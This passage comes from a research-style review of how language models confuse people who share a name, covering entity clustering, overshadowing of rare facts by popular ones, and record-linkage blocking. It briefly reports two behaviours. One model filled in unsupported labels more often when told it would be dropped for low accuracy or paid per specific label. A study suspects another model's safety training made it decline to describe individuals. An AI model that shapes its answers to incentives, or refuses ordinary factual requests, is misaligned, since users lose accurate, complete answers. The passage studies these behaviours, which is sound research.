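Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how much difference the surrounding words make. They used 164,516 sentences in which each name is labeled as referring to one of 7,877 people, places or organizations. To let the model use the whole sentence, they entered each sentence twice and took the vector for the last token of the name in the second copy. They then checked whether vectors for the same entity lay close together and apart from the others.

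For each person, the researchers averaged the vectors of all mentions to find a center. They then assigned every mention to its nearest center. If T is the set of mentions that truly refer to a person and A is the set assigned to that person's center, then

- purity = |T ∩ A| / |A|
- inverse purity = |T ∩ A| / |T|

Low purity means that the person's cluster includes other people's mentions, as in a conflation. Low inverse purity means that some of the person's own mentions are in other clusters, as in a split. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

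Suppose there are ten mentions each of Anna Berg the chemist and Anna Berg the lawyer, and two of the chemist's mentions lie closer to the lawyer's center. The chemist's cluster has eight mentions, all correct, so its purity is 1 and its inverse purity is 0.8. The lawyer's cluster has twelve mentions, of which ten are correct, so its purity is 0.83 and its inverse purity is 1. The F1 scores are 0.89 for the chemist's cluster and 0.91 for the lawyer's.

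Distances can mislead in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Sakata and colleagues gave every mention a random vector of 4,096 numbers, the F1 score was 0.99, although the vectors contained no information. In 20 dimensions, the score for random vectors fell to 0.01, while Llama-2 7B still scored about 0.9. They therefore reduced all vectors to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate labeled groups. The labels were the true identities, so the projection used information that the model itself isn't given.

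They controlled for two sources of difficulty. The first is ambiguity, the uncertainty about whom or what a name refers to. They measured it by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a name's mentions that refer to candidate i. In their data "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives about 0.3 bits. "Oxford" means the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives about 1.7 bits. The ambiguous part of the data had 602 names shared by 1,386 people, places and organizations.

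The second is variability, or how much the names for one person or thing differ. The researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer name, and averaged the results over all pairs. Variability creates a risk of splitting one entity into several, while ambiguity creates a risk of conflation.

They then plotted F1 against each kind of difficulty and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the average F1 across easy and hard cases. For ambiguous names, the best layer of each of the five models scored between 0.80 (GPT-2) and 0.89 (Llama-2 13B). For variable names, the range was 0.66 to 0.84. The scores for Llama-2 7B show how they develop across layers:

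| Layer | Ambiguous names (AUC) | Variable names (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any processing) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 (last) | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At layer 0, representations of the country of Georgia and the US state of Georgia are mixed together, but by layer 8 they form separate groups. The starting score of 0.38 matches that of a baseline that ignores context and gives each name one fixed random vector.

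Most of the rise on ambiguous names comes in the first layer, earlier than names seem to be assembled in the experiments with Diana and with split words. The vector probably contains little more than traces of the surrounding words by then. Those traces can be enough to separate the two Georgias, because sentences about the country and the state use different words, but they may not represent either place. Separating variable names takes more layers, and the ability fades toward the last layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with it.

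The scores are also inflated. Even in 20 dimensions, a baseline that gave every occurrence its own random vector scored 0.67 on ambiguous names. Each mention pulls its own center slightly toward itself, and with only two or three candidates per name, chance accounts for much of the rest of that score. The data also leave out anyone with fewer than five mentions, and the test can't detect a confusion with someone who isn't in the data. It therefore provides little evidence about rarely mentioned people.

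### From separate vectors to separate answers

Separate vectors are useful only if they influence what the model writes. Sakata and colleagues tested this by inserting the vector of a mention into a multiple-choice question for Llama-2 13B, such as whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. The wrong option was always the closest neighbor of the right one. The model answered correctly about 74% of the time with vectors from early layers, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on names with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18, so a person's mentions can form a distinct cluster without the model reliably using it.

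To test for splits, the researchers also asked Llama-2 7B when an organization was founded or where it had its headquarters, using different names for the same organization. When the names were similar, 71% of the answers matched the most common answer, compared with 39% when the names differed greatly.

A model can also give different answers when its vectors are close together. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words such as "bank" in three models. The vectors for a riverbank and a financial bank were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones, but the predictions for the next word differed most at the end. In the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance between the two meanings was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and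 0.42 in the late layers. When the researchers swapped the late-layer vectors between two sentences, about 95% of the ten most likely next words switched with them, so the small remaining difference was enough to determine the prediction. The study included only word pairs whose two contexts led to clearly different predictions, so it doesn't show how often context fails.

In both experiments, the sentence revealed the meaning. A user who asks only "When was Anna Berg born?" gives the model no birth year, city or occupation. The vector for the name is then the same whichever woman the user has in mind, even if the model separates the two well in other sentences.

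### A famous name in an ordinary life

*When the Text Is Silent*, the source of the altered names of public figures discussed earlier, also tested what happens when a text includes or omits distinguishing details. The researchers started with the 1,000 most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia in the year to October 2026 and removed five that did not describe an individual. They gave each of the remaining 995 public figures up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one unrelated synthetic name. They excluded control names that belonged to well-known people.

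They then wrote short texts about an ordinary person and inserted each name into the same text. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. The instructions told them to use only what the text stated or clearly implied and otherwise to answer that they could not determine the label. There were four kinds of text:

- An explicit conflict stated facts that were false of the famous person, for instance that the person was a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg.
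- An implicit conflict conveyed such facts indirectly, through a birth year, a description of the work or a local reference.
- A consistent text stated facts that were true of the famous person.
- A silent text gave none of these facts and said, for example, that the person had joined a community choir.

When a famous name and a synthetic name appear in the same text, any difference in the models' choices must come from the name. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the name changed how often the models chose the famous person's attributes.

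| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures recognized by name | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Explicit or implicit conflict, all three attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent text, occupation | 0 | 0 | +17.0 |
| Silent text, age bracket | 0 | 0 | +14.9 |
| Silent text, country | 0 | 0 | +6.8 |

When a text contradicted facts about the famous person, no model ever used those facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 6% of occupations wrong in the implicit conflicts, but those errors did not tend toward the famous person's occupation.

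GPT-5.6 Luna behaved differently when the text didn't give a person's occupation, age or country. Given a text in which Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it labeled her occupation as entertainment, on the grounds that Sheryl Crow is an entertainer. It gave 359 such unsupported labels, and 354 of them were true of the famous person with that name. A fact-checker who looked up the name would have approved nearly all of them. The same weakness in fact-checking let the merged biography of Dick Hanley score 100%.

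The effect depended on the full name. Controls that shared only a first name or surname had no effect, and names one edit away from the famous person's led to that person's attributes in about 1% of cases. The difference for occupation was 17.2 points among figures GPT-5.6 Luna had recognized and zero among those it had not, although there were only 14 of the latter. Figures whose Wikipedia pages drew steady attention all year had a difference of 30.7 points, compared with 7.3 for those whose pages had a single month's spike.

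Gender followed a different pattern. All three models often inferred it from the name, synthetic or famous, even when the text didn't state it. The researchers treated this as an inference from naming customs and left gender out of the main comparison.

The zeros for the other two models show that a model can recognize a name and still leave the label open. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) also found no general tendency for models to answer from memory when the text gave no answer. They gave nine models Wikipedia introductions and versions of them with invented names, dates and numbers, and included questions that the text did not answer. If familiar names encouraged models to answer from memory, the models should have handled these questions better in the invented versions. On the questions that called for reasoning, most of the differences were not statistically significant,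 with one small model doing 4.2 points better in the invented versions and another doing 5.5 points worse.

But a name may still have influenced a model that correctly answers "cannot determine". In another experiment, the same three models rated job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, based on a note that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had never filled in a famous person's occupation, rated applicants with famous names 0.28 points higher than those with neutral names, who averaged 1.08. GPT-5.6 Luna rated them 0.22 points higher, but this result did not pass the stricter test on the part of the sample the researchers had reserved for confirmation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost everyone a 5.

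Even mentioning someone else's name could change the ratings. On the same sparse notes, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings rose by 0.19 points when a sentence said the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport. On detailed notes, the same sentence lowered them by 0.25 points.

### Disagreement, silence and match weights

These results partly resemble a calculation with match weights. In the Anna Berg example, disagreement on birth year, occupation and city subtracts 9.8 bits from the evidence for a merge, almost exactly what the shared name adds. If the text omits those details, nothing is subtracted, because a missing field has a weight of zero. The odds then depend only on the prior and the name, and the name can determine the outcome, as it sometimes did for GPT-5.6 Luna.

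A text that mentions a famous name may well be about the famous person. If 95 of every 100 texts that mention a Sheryl Crow are about the singer, "entertainer" is a good guess for a text chosen at random. GPT-5.6 Luna's labels may therefore have been reasonable guesses about who the person was. They were wrong because the task was to label what the text supported, and the text supported no occupation. Always assuming that the name refers to the singer is also unfair to the other Sheryl Crows, because the assumption would be right in 95% of texts but wrong in every text about them.

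The resemblance may be superficial when the text conflicts with what the model has learned about the singer. A model that weighed the evidence would treat the "plumber in Winnipeg" as a different person and disregard everything it had learned about the singer. But a model could also label her a plumber by copying the word from the text, without determining whether she is the singer. Both models would score zero in this experiment, because the conflicting texts supplied an answer for every attribute. A text that called Sheryl Crow a plumber but omitted her age would distinguish them. A model that filled in the singer's age would have followed the text on occupation but still merged the two women. None of the four kinds of text contradicted one attribute while omitting another.

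The experiment has other limits. The texts were short and artificial, and each model answered each prompt only once. The task was to choose labels, whereas users normally ask for a description and don't forbid the model to use what it has learned. The remembered person was always the famous one, so the results show how a celebrity's facts can attach to an unknown namesake but don't show whether models mix up two obscure people, such as the chemist and the lawyer.

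### Incentives and safeguards

Adding one sentence to the instructions made GPT-5.6 Luna fill in more attributes. The researchers tried three such sentences: a demand for speed, a warning that the project would drop annotators with low accuracy, and an offer of a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". The table again shows the difference, in percentage points, between famous and synthetic names in silent texts.

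| Instruction | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Demand for speed | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Warning about accuracy | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for specific labels | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

None of these sentences contains information about who the person is. In record linkage terms, they move the threshold for accepting a match while the evidence stays the same. The warning is the most troubling of the three because a researcher might add it to improve the data. With the warning, 97.6% of the unsupported labels were still true of the famous person, so if a model treats accuracy as truth about the world, the warning could lead it to give more of them. The other two models stayed at or below 0.1 points throughout, and all three models did so when the text contradicted the famous person's facts.

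The researchers also tested two safeguards. The first was a reminder that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. The second, name masking, replaced the name with a neutral placeholder. Both reduced the difference to zero for all three attributes. In linkage terms, the reminder sets the prior probability of a match to zero, and masking removes the name's weight.

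The safeguards' drawbacks appeared mainly in the gender labels. When the text indicated gender through pronouns, GPT-5.6 Luna labeled it correctly 85.9% of the time without a safeguard but only 77.7% with the reminder. It also declined to answer in 11.2% of cases, up from 8.0%. The warning about one kind of inference apparently also suppressed another that the text supported. The reminder hardly affected the other two models. Masking raised accuracy on gender to 100% for all three because it left pronouns as the only evidence. On occupation, age and country, accuracy stayed at 99% or higher with either safeguard when the text stated the facts.

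Another drawback is that the reminder's claim that the person is not the public figure is false whenever the text is about the singer. This does little harm when a model only labels what a text states, but it could mislead a chatbot that has to answer questions about her.

Masking depends on software that finds every name, and it can remove information that a study of names or identity needs. The researchers also used it as a check. They labeled each text with and without the name and kept the masked answer when the two differed. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9% but doubled the number of queries. The check works because the rest of the text contains enough information for the task. It would fail on a question about when Anna Berg was born, because only the name tells the model who the question is about.

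## Rare people beside famous ones

Suppose a model's training data contains 40 documents about Anna Berg the chemist and 3 about Anna Berg the lawyer. If users ask about the two women in the same proportion, a question that gives only the name is about 13 times as likely to concern the chemist. The ratio of documents then corresponds to the prior odds in record linkage.

The earlier example started from one true match among a million documents. Here the name has already narrowed the candidates to two, so the prior is much less extreme, at 40 to 3 (3.7 bits) in the chemist's favor. The weights from that example show how far one detail should shift these odds. If the user writes "the lawyer Anna Berg", the occupation agrees with the lawyer's, which multiplies her odds by 30 (0.90/0.03), and disagrees with the chemist's, which multiplies the chemist's odds by about 0.1 (0.10/0.97). Together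 these favor the lawyer by a factor of about 290, so the odds that the user means her become 290 × 3/40, or about 22 to 1. For the two to be equally likely, the chemist would need about 290 times as many documents as the lawyer.

If frequency works this way inside a language model, a clear detail should usually outweigh a moderate difference in fame. A tenfold increase in the ratio of documents should also multiply the odds of the wrong answer by ten. Published experiments contain enough figures to check both predictions.

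### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Overshadowing occurs when a frequent association displaces a rare one that shares most of its wording. To measure it, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides each statement in the training data into shared wording, distinguishing wording and an answer. In the question "When did the lawyer Anna Berg graduate?", the distinguishing wording is "lawyer". The other six words would be the same in a question about the chemist Anna Berg, and the answer is a year. If the model answers with the chemist's year, her facts have overshadowed the lawyer's.

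The measure compares how often the model gives the chemist's answer to each question:

- recall rate: RR = P(chemist's answer | question about the chemist)
- hallucination rate: HR = P(chemist's answer | question about the lawyer)
- relative hallucination rate: R = HR/RR

If the model gives the chemist's year in 90% of replies about the chemist and 60% of replies about the lawyer, R is 0.67. An R of 0 means that the model never gives the chemist's year when asked about the lawyer, and an R of 1 means that it gives that year equally often for both women. R excludes wrong answers that belong to neither woman, so it measures conflation more closely than an ordinary error rate does.

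Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities. Relative popularity P is m/n, where m and n are the numbers of training statements about the more and the less popular subject. Relative length L is the length of the shared and distinguishing wording together, divided by the length of the distinguishing wording alone, counted in tokens. S is the size of the model. They find that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

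- R(P) = α log(P/P_c)
- R(L) = β log(L/L_c)
- R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The constants come from fitting the lines to experimental results. On each line, every tenfold increase in P adds the same number of percentage points to R.

For the two Anna Bergs, P is 40/3, or about 13.3. If every word is one token, L is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. If a user writes "the Malmö tenancy lawyer Anna Berg", L falls to (6 + 3)/3 = 3, so the law predicts fewer merges.

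L is also 7 in an example from the paper, in which a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". The singer and the politician share no name, but "famous" and "North Korea" are so strongly associated with Kim that "singer" had too little influence on the answer. As in the case of the court reporter Martin Bernklau, context alone was enough to attach a description to the wrong person. In a similar case, DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper on scaling laws to Kaplan, who wrote a different, much better-known paper on the subject.

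### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, so that nothing learned elsewhere could affect the results. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 with L fixed at 5, and varied L with P fixed at 5:1. The models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language and used the lines from the random-token experiments to predict the rates. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%.

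*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the work, gives rates for four values of P. Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on random tokens and on questions about when or where invented events took place. The rate for the Anna Bergs in the last column of the table is a linear interpolation in log P between the measured rates for 10:1 and 25:1.

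| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Anna Bergs, 13.3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 81% |
| Pythia 2.8B, random tokens | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 70% |
| Pythia 160M, random tokens | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 55% |
| Llama-2 7B, places | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% | 54% |
| Llama-2 7B, dates | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% | 47% |
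| Pythia 410M, dates | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% | 17% |

R always rises with P, but by very different amounts. A line through Llama-2's rates on random tokens rises about 23 percentage points per tenfold increase in P, compared with about 10 for Pythia 410M on dates and about 60 for Pythia 1B on random tokens. The level of R also depends heavily on the task. At 10:1, R for the same Llama-2 model was 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on dates, and no single curve could have predicted both to within 8%. The estimates for the Anna Bergs range from 17% to 81%, which is too wide to be useful as a forecast.

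A straight line also can't hold at every ratio. Llama-2's line for random tokens passes 100% at about 90:1. Extended down to equal numbers of documents, it still gives an R of 56%, although neither woman would then be better known.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect as overgeneralization. When the same answer follows the shared wording many times in training, the model learns to predict the answer from that wording alone, and the distinguishing tokens lose their influence. They support this with an upper bound on the model's error for new statements about the popular subject. The bound shrinks as m and L grow, so the popular pattern generalizes better under the same conditions that raise R. However, the bound doesn't cover errors about the rare subject, so the link between this generalization and those errors is plausible but unproven.

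### Frequency is not simply a prior

These rates are far higher than prior odds would justify. In the random-token data, the distinguishing tokens always determine the right answer, and the models went through the training set 40 times, so a reader who weighed frequency against evidence would have an R close to 0 at any ratio. Llama-2's R of 78.5% at 10:1 means that changing the distinguishing tokens made little difference to how often it gave the popular answer. In terms of record linkage, its match weight for those tokens was far too low.

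The second prediction also fails. If the recall rate is close to 100%, R is roughly the probability of the wrong answer, and R/(1 − R) is its odds. When the ratio rose from 10:1 to 100:1, Llama-2's odds on dates rose from 0.84 to 2.39, a factor of 2.8 rather than the predicted 10. On questions about gender, the factor was 1.6. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the factor on places was 7.8. Frequency shifts the answers in the direction that a prior would, but the size of the shift varies from task to task.

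*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about real scientists, each with a correct and a wrong candidate, and measured the candidates' fame by the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia pages. In every setting tested, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. If fame acted as a prior, they should have erred more often. GPT's error rate at its high setting was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise, and Claude's at its low setting was 17.4% compared with 34.2%.

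This may be because fame has two effects. A model has seen more text about a famous scientist, which makes it more likely to produce the name, but it has also learned more facts that can rule the scientist out. Similarly, a linkage program would find more disagreements to subtract from the match score if one of the records were longer. But the two candidates in these questions had different names. If they shared a name, the model would first have to work out that the facts about the famous person were about someone else.

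### Random tokens are not names

The experiments differ from cases of real namesakes in several ways. For example, random tokens have no meaning, so a model can't use what it knows about lawyers to guess where one might work. In ordinary text, "lawyer" makes a law degree likely and a chemistry prize unlikely, even if the model has never read about this lawyer. That may be one reason rates for Llama-2 were lower in ordinary language than on random tokens.

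L is also a crude measure of evidence, because it counts tokens rather than information. The word "lawyer" distinguishes the two women better than the longer phrase "who lives in Sweden", which is true of both. This problem hardly arises with random tokens, which are all about equally informative, so a longer detail is always better evidence. In real text, a match weight should predict merges better than length does, but these experiments did not compare the two.

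L also depends on how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a name. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register and 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 in all twelve. "Emily" can be one token where "Emilee" is two. Splitting a name lengthens the shared wording, so the law as written would predict more merges for namesakes called Emilee than for namesakes called Emily. Among the more common names, 47% of those associated with white voters were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of those associated with Black voters. If token length affects merging, it could therefore affect some groups more than others, but nobody has shown that it does.

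The ordinary-language tasks resemble real text more closely but test conflation less directly. In one set of training examples about places, five unrelated events all had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had the answer "Istanbul". A model that answered "Dubai" to the sixth question was favoring a common answer and had not necessarily confused the people or companies involved.

Finally, P is a ratio, so the law gives the same prediction for 40 documents against 3 as for 40,000 against 3,000. With 3,000 documents, the lawyer is hardly obscure, and a model has had many chances to learn about her. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Blind Men and the Elephant* that each count matters separately. They wrote 1,094 questions to which documents give conflicting answers, such as whether Mother Teresa's birthday was 26 or 27 August, and counted the web documents that supported each answer.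 They then put the questions to 32 models without giving them any documents.

When support for the majority answer was one standard deviation higher, responses that gave neither answer or contained an error were 10 percentage points less common, and responses that gave only one answer were 14 points more common. When support for the minority answer was one standard deviation higher, responses that gave both answers were 15 points more common. The counts came from a public collection of web pages, not the models' training data, and both answers were about the same person. Still, the results suggest that what a model can recall about the lawyer depends on how many documents there are about her, not only on how many more there are about the chemist.

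### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models overshadow rare facts more because they compress text into general patterns more efficiently. If so, merges would become more frequent as models grow. Their 2024 results support this conclusion only weakly. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for one 17 times as large, but it did not rise steadily in between. At ratios of 50:1 and 100:1, the smallest model had higher rates than the largest.

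Evidence from 2026 mostly shows that larger models recall obscure subjects better. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe people, places and other subjects. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognize the subject in 54.75% of cases on average, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. Errors in individual details fell by only about a quarter. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also links factual recall to model size and topic frequency.

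Pan and colleagues' test comes closest to the original claim because it includes a common answer that could displace a rarer one. As the Qwen3.5 models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the share of responses with only one of the two answers rose from 17% to 59%. The share with no correct answer fell from 81% to 8.5%, so the rise in one-answer responses does not by itself show stronger overshadowing. Among responses with at least one correct answer and no wrong one, the share with both rose from 9% to 35%.

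Larger models can therefore have more facts at risk of overshadowing without being more prone to it. The chemist's graduation year can overshadow the lawyer's only if the model has learned something about the lawyer. None of the newer tests measures R, so the effect of size on merging in current models is still unknown. But the tests do rule out the idea that mistakes about rare people keep increasing with model size.

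### What models recall about long-tail people

In 2023 researchers mostly attributed errors about rare subjects to limited memory. Kandpal and colleagues reported that even scaled-up models struggled to learn facts that rarely appeared in their training data. PopQA, a test with about 14,300 questions on subjects of varying popularity, became a standard way to measure the problem. *RPDR*, a 2026 paper on retrieval by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, adds that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones they have stored.

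For recent models, limited memory is no longer the main explanation, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts a model has encoded from facts it can recall. They compared the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the rarely viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the popular ones. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the rarely viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the popular ones.

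Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rarely viewed pages and by 11 for the popular ones. Across the models designed to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. Reasoning would have helped little with the rare facts if the models had never learned them.

The more common failure changed with model size. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But the share that a model had encoded but could not recall without reasoning grew, to as much as 40%. These facts come from Wikipedia, which companies probably favor in their training data. Facts about an ordinary lawyer who appears in three local news items may be much less likely to be encoded.

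Calderon and colleagues tested recall with specific questions. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, or return an empty list if they didn't know it. Precision is the share of listed statements that a collection of reference texts supports. Recall here is the share of facts in those texts that the model listed. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements in Wikidata, a public database, and tested 200 subjects in each of three groups.

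| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34.0% | 69.0% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| 20 to 49 | 34.0% | 64.2% | 36.8% | 42.8% |
| 50 or more | 47.2% | 62.2% | 47.2% | 48.0% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both recalled more about popular subjects, but GPT-5.4's precision fell with popularity while DeepSeek V3.2's rose. A third model, Llama 4 Scout, listed about 9% of the facts in every popularity group. GPT-5.4's precision could fall even if it knew no less about famous subjects. The instructions asked for 50 to 100 facts or more about very popular subjects and as few as 5 about others, so the model had to go beyond the basic facts for the most popular ones. The reference texts also cover only part of what is true about a famous subject, so some correct statements counted as unsupported.

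People were the hardest of ten kinds of subject for all three models. In a separate test with 100 people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of them, compared with at most 16 for any other kind of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to discuss individuals. It listed only 13.5% of the reference facts about people, but 69.1% of its statements were supported. DeepSeek V3.2 listed nearly as many of the facts, 12.6%, but it made up or took from elsewhere much more of what it said, and only 28.7% of its statements were supported.

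Giordano and Razniewski removed subjects with ambiguous names, so their results can't show how many of the unsupported statements were true of a namesake. Calderon and colleagues also required their questions to be unambiguous.

### Nothing learned, or someone else's facts

A wrong answer about a rare person has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned nothing about her and made up something plausible, or it may have given a better-known person's facts instead of hers.

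A wrong answer sometimes gives evidence that the model stored something about the person. In an example from Giordano and Razniewski, one model gave Mikhail Pashnin's date of birth as 11 May 1986, while the reference has 11 May 1989. The model almost certainly had some information about him, because the day and month are right.

A model's probabilities can also give some indication of whether it has learned a fact. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95% and checked how it had ranked the correct answer. For Mistral-7B, the median rank was 6 on questions about common facts and 42 on PopQA. In about 35% of the PopQA cases, the correct answer ranked below the top 100. A rank that low suggests that the model had learned little or nothing about the fact. But overshadowing also lowers the rank of the correct answer, so the rank alone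 can't distinguish it from missing knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors based on a model's associations with a subject from errors unrelated to those associations. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, association-based errors occurred mainly with popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, these errors were rare (1%), as were correct answers (5%). This favors the first explanation for obscure subjects in a small model. This result may not apply to an obscure person with a famous name, because the name itself has strong associations.

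The researchers wrote the training data for the overshadowing experiments, so they could tell whose answer the model gave. But a high R doesn't show that the model had learned the rare answer. Even if it had learned nothing from the single statement about the rare subject, the shared wording would still lead it to the popular answer. The best evidence that the model had learned rare answers is that a different decoding method, from the same paper, recovered some of them without further training.

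The same problem is more obvious in one of their examples from real text. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo, a model with public training data, named Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. The model apparently gave the men's names because it had learned no rarer association for them to displace.

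Calderon and colleagues can tell whether a model has stored a fact, but they don't record whose fact appears when recall fails. The experiment with famous names in ordinary lives, described earlier, did record whose facts appeared, but its ordinary people were invented, so the models could not have learned anything about them. A study needs both measurements to separate the possible causes:

| | The answer is the better-known person's | The answer is neither person's |
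|---|---|---|
| The model has stored the rare person's fact | overshadowing | failed recall |
| The model has not stored it | a namesake's fact fills the gap | fabrication |

Both errors in the middle column are conflations, but more text about the rare person would be a more obvious fix for the lower error than the upper.

### A closed-book test with namesakes

A test of this kind would ask about pairs of namesakes without supplying any documents in the prompt. The most controlled version would use invented people, as in the experiments with synthetic biographies, so that researchers could set the number of training documents about each person. The rarer person might have 1, 3, 10 or 30 documents, and the better-known one 1, 10 or 100 times as many. Varying both numbers would show whether merging depends only on the ratio, as the overshadowing law assumes, or also on the number of documents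 about the rarer person.

Each pair would need a control in which only the shared name changes. Researchers would train one model on 40 documents about Anna Berg the chemist and 3 about Anna Berg the lawyer. They would train a second model on the same documents, with the chemist renamed Karin Holm. They would then ask both models, "In what year was the lawyer Anna Berg born?" The correct answer is 1984. The chemist was born in 1971, and any other year belongs to neither woman. A model might also decline to answer.

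If 1971 appears more often when the chemist is also called Anna Berg, the shared name is the cause. The control is needed because a guessed year will sometimes match the chemist's by chance, about 2% of the time using the u-probability from the earlier example. With full birth dates, chance matches would be very rare. If the true rates were 10% with a shared name and 2% without, about 140 pairs in each condition would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

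The researchers would also have to check whether the model had stored the lawyer's year. Following Calderon and colleagues, they could give the model the beginning of a training document about the lawyer, stopping just before the year, and see whether it produces 1984. Each wrong answer would then fall into one of the four cells of the table.

The questions should also vary in their distinguishing details. Some would give only the name, some would add "lawyer", and others a longer but less informative phrase, such as "who lives in Sweden". Match weights predict that "lawyer" would prevent more merges, which would mean that the amount of information matters more than length. If the longer phrase prevented more, length would matter in its own right.

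Invented biographies can't show how often a model trained on the web merges real people. To measure that, researchers could test a model with public training data, such as OLMo, on real namesakes who appear in different numbers of documents. They could start with Pan and colleagues' method of counting the documents behind each answer. But a search for "Anna Berg" returns documents about every woman with that name. To count the lawyer's documents, researchers would first have to decide which ones are about her, which is itself a record linkage problem.

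## Blocking: what brings two people's documents together

Searching for every document that contains "Anna Berg" resembles blocking, a technique used in record linkage. A program that uses blocking groups records into blocks that share a chosen key, such as a surname or a postal code, and compares only records in the same block. This saves time, but the choice of key also determines which pairs of documents can be matched.

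### Comparisons saved and matches kept

Two files of a million records each make 10¹² pairs. At a million comparisons per second, a program would need nearly 12 days to compare them all. If it compares only records with the same value of a key, and the key has 1,000 equally common values, each block contains 1,000 records from each file, which make a million pairs. The 1,000 blocks together contain 10⁹ pairs, which the program could compare in about 17 minutes.

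The reduction ratio is the share of comparisons that blocking saves. *BlockingPy* (2025), which describes a software package for blocking, gives the formula for two files A and B:

reduction ratio = 1 − Σ |Aᵢ| × |Bᵢ| / (|A| × |B|),

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the records from each file in block i. In the example, the ratio is 1 − 10⁹/10¹², or 99.9%. The other measure is pair completeness, which *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (2019) equates with recall:

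pair completeness = true matches that share a block / all true matches

Both measures are closely related to the m- and u-probabilities. Blocking keeps a true match if its two records agree on the key, so pair completeness is the key's m-probability. It also keeps two records of different people if they agree on the key, so the share of comparisons that remains is almost exactly the key's u-probability. A good key therefore has a high m and a low u, like any field that is useful for matching.

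Real blocks are rarely equal in size. If the key is the surname, the share of pairs that remains is the chance that two people have the same surname. With the South Korean figure of 0.086, 86 billion of the 10¹² pairs would remain, and more than half of them would be pairs of people named Kim. With the Spanish figure, about 4.3 billion would remain.

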